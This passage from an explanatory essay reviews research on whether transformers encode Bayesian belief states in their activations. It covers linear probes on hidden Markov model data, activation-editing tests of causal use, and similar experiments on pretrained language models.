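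In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for a posterior in a transformer's activations. Their data came from hidden Markov models, where an ideal predictor keeps a belief state, a posterior over the hidden states given the symbols so far. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. In a version where the symbols are strong evidence of the state, each state persists with probability 0.9 and produces its own symbol with probability 0.85. If the predictor starts with equal probabilities and sees an A, it assigns 0.85 to A's state and 0.075 to each of the others. If a B follows, the predictor allows for a possible change of state and applies Bayes' rule, which gives 0.355 for A's state, 0.593 for B's and 0.052 for the third.

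Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, and the points for all sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol, recorded 64 activations for each sequence, and fitted a linear map, called a linear probe, from the activations to the exact belief states. The probe reproduced the fractal. It still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they paired activations with the wrong belief states, the fractal disappeared.

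Belief states contain more than the next prediction. Laplace's rule, for example, gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 both before any data and after 50 ones and 50 zeros, but another 1 raises this to 2/3 in the first case and only to 0.505 in the second. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers keep such distinctions, using a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-bit prediction. Distances between the points decoded from the transformer's activations corresponded closely to distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and much less to distances between predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers had to combine activations from all layers to find this geometry.

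A model can predict well without such a layout. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves this second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. This transformer and an ideally trained network would make the same predictions by different means, as the table and the counter do.

A transformer may also reach a belief state by an unusual route. Bayes' rule calculates each belief state from the previous one, whereas attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied transformers trained on Mess3. They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each past symbol, as if it were the only symbol observed:

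Pr(state) + Σₛ [Pr(state | symbol at position s) − Pr(state)].

For an A followed by a B in the version above, the formula gives 0.514, 0.630 and −0.145, which can't all be probabilities because one is negative. In a one-layer transformer, the feed-forward part that follows attention then reshapes the result into roughly the correct geometry. So the network approximates the posterior without updating an earlier posterior step by step.

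### Decoding and use

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network uses the belief states to carry out Bayesian updating. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, shows how little successful decoding may establish. He trained two-layer transformers on a hidden Markov process with four states, in three versions that differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. He then decoded the exact beliefs from the trained network, from an untrained one with the same design, and from a plain list of the last four symbols. The average divergences from the exact beliefs were these:

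| Evidence about the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Moderate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
| Weak | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference to how well the beliefs could be decoded. They depend mostly on recent symbols, and even an untrained transformer preserves these, much as the lookup table's memory contains the posterior mean. In Shai and colleagues' network, however, the decoding error fell during training.

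To test whether a network uses a belief state, one has to change that state and check whether the output changes as Bayes' rule requires. In the Mess3 example, the probability that the next token is A after A and B is 0.348. If the network's belief state is edited to assign probability 1 to the first hidden state, that probability should rise to 0.773.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, made edits of this kind in Shai and colleagues' network. An ordinary linear probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. They also fitted probes with a penalty on large weights and kept the one whose edits worked best. Its decoding error was about 40 times that of the ordinary probe, but its edits mostly shifted the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. The mean squared error after editing was 0.002,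 compared with 0.21 for the ordinary probe.

The difference comes from how the two methods choose their weights. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, an ordinary probe gives each direction the weight

covariance with the belief / variance of the direction.

A direction that barely varies can get a very large weight. With a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001, the weight is 10, while a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 10 gets only 0.1. If the penalty adds 1 to each variance, the weights become about 0.001 and 0.09. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for 92% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. So the network has a belief representation that affects its output, but the most accurate probe did not find it.

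X ran a different test, sorting activations into four groups and swapping them between sequences. With clear evidence, a swap within a group changed the output by 0.009 nats and a swap between groups changed it by 0.236. With weak evidence, the figures were 0.001 and 0.003, so an activation's group had almost no effect on predictions. This doesn't rule out a continuous belief state, which doesn't require separate groups.

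Both studies edited activations at the end of the last layer. Later positions in a transformer don't use those activations, so the edits can't affect later predictions. In this respect, the edits are like changing one entry in the lookup table. They test how the network turns a belief state into a prediction, but not how it updates the belief state. To test updating, a study would edit an earlier layer and check whether the predictions after several more symbols match those Bayes' rule gives from the altered belief, as the counter's prediction did when it went from 3/4 to 7/9. A one-layer transformer would fail this test because its attention uses only the symbols and their positions, so no belief state passes from one position to the next.

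### Evidence from language models

Researchers usually have no exact posterior to look for in pretrained language models, so some give the models artificial tasks. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions came to resemble the distribution, and its activations lay on smooth curves as the mean or the spread varied. They then tried to shift the mean of the predictions from 300 to 500 by changing the activations. Moving the activations in a straight line made the predicted spread much too wide, whereas following the curve kept it closer to the correct value.

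These edits show that the curve affects the output, but they are weaker evidence that the model represents a posterior over the mean and spread. After a hundred or more numbers, the posterior is concentrated near one pair of values, so a point estimate would look much the same. Short lists would be a better test, because two of them can suggest the same mean and spread but leave different amounts of uncertainty about them.

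Removing a representation tests whether the model depends on it. Chlon and colleagues' patching experiment showed that counts of coin flips inside a language model influence its predictions, but a similar test of a different representation found little effect. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) identified a direction in the activations of the open model Pythia-410M that varied with the model's uncertainty. They gave the model prompts with up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and compared its uncertainty with an exact posterior. Removing the direction from five layers lowered the direction's correlation with uncertainty from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's agreement with the posterior changed by less than 1%. They concluded that the direction is a "representational trace" of inference and does not carry it out.

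DeepSeek-V2-Lite's activations had a similar low-dimensional geometry, but their position along its main axis had almost no correlation with the posterior, and the model's uncertainty was off by 0.59 bits on average. Finding this geometry in a language model is therefore not enough to conclude that the model tracks evidence as a Bayesian would.

There is still little evidence from ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, without knowing what hidden variable they might represent. Levinson found 13 candidates. If a candidate encodes a mixture of possibilities, its full set of coordinates should predict the next token better than any single feature in it. Five candidates passed this test on at least one kind of sample, and none of three randomly assembled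 groups did.

Only one of the five also showed some response to steering. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text. Its steering score was 0.42, but one of the random groups reached 0.36. Its predictive advantage disappeared for samples away from the corners, where a model would be uncertain between possibilities. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a way to get an exact belief state for comparison. A language model writes ordinary-looking text while the experimenters subtly steer it in one of eight directions, switching directions according to a Markov process they chose. Because they know the hidden variable, they can test whether another model tracks it.
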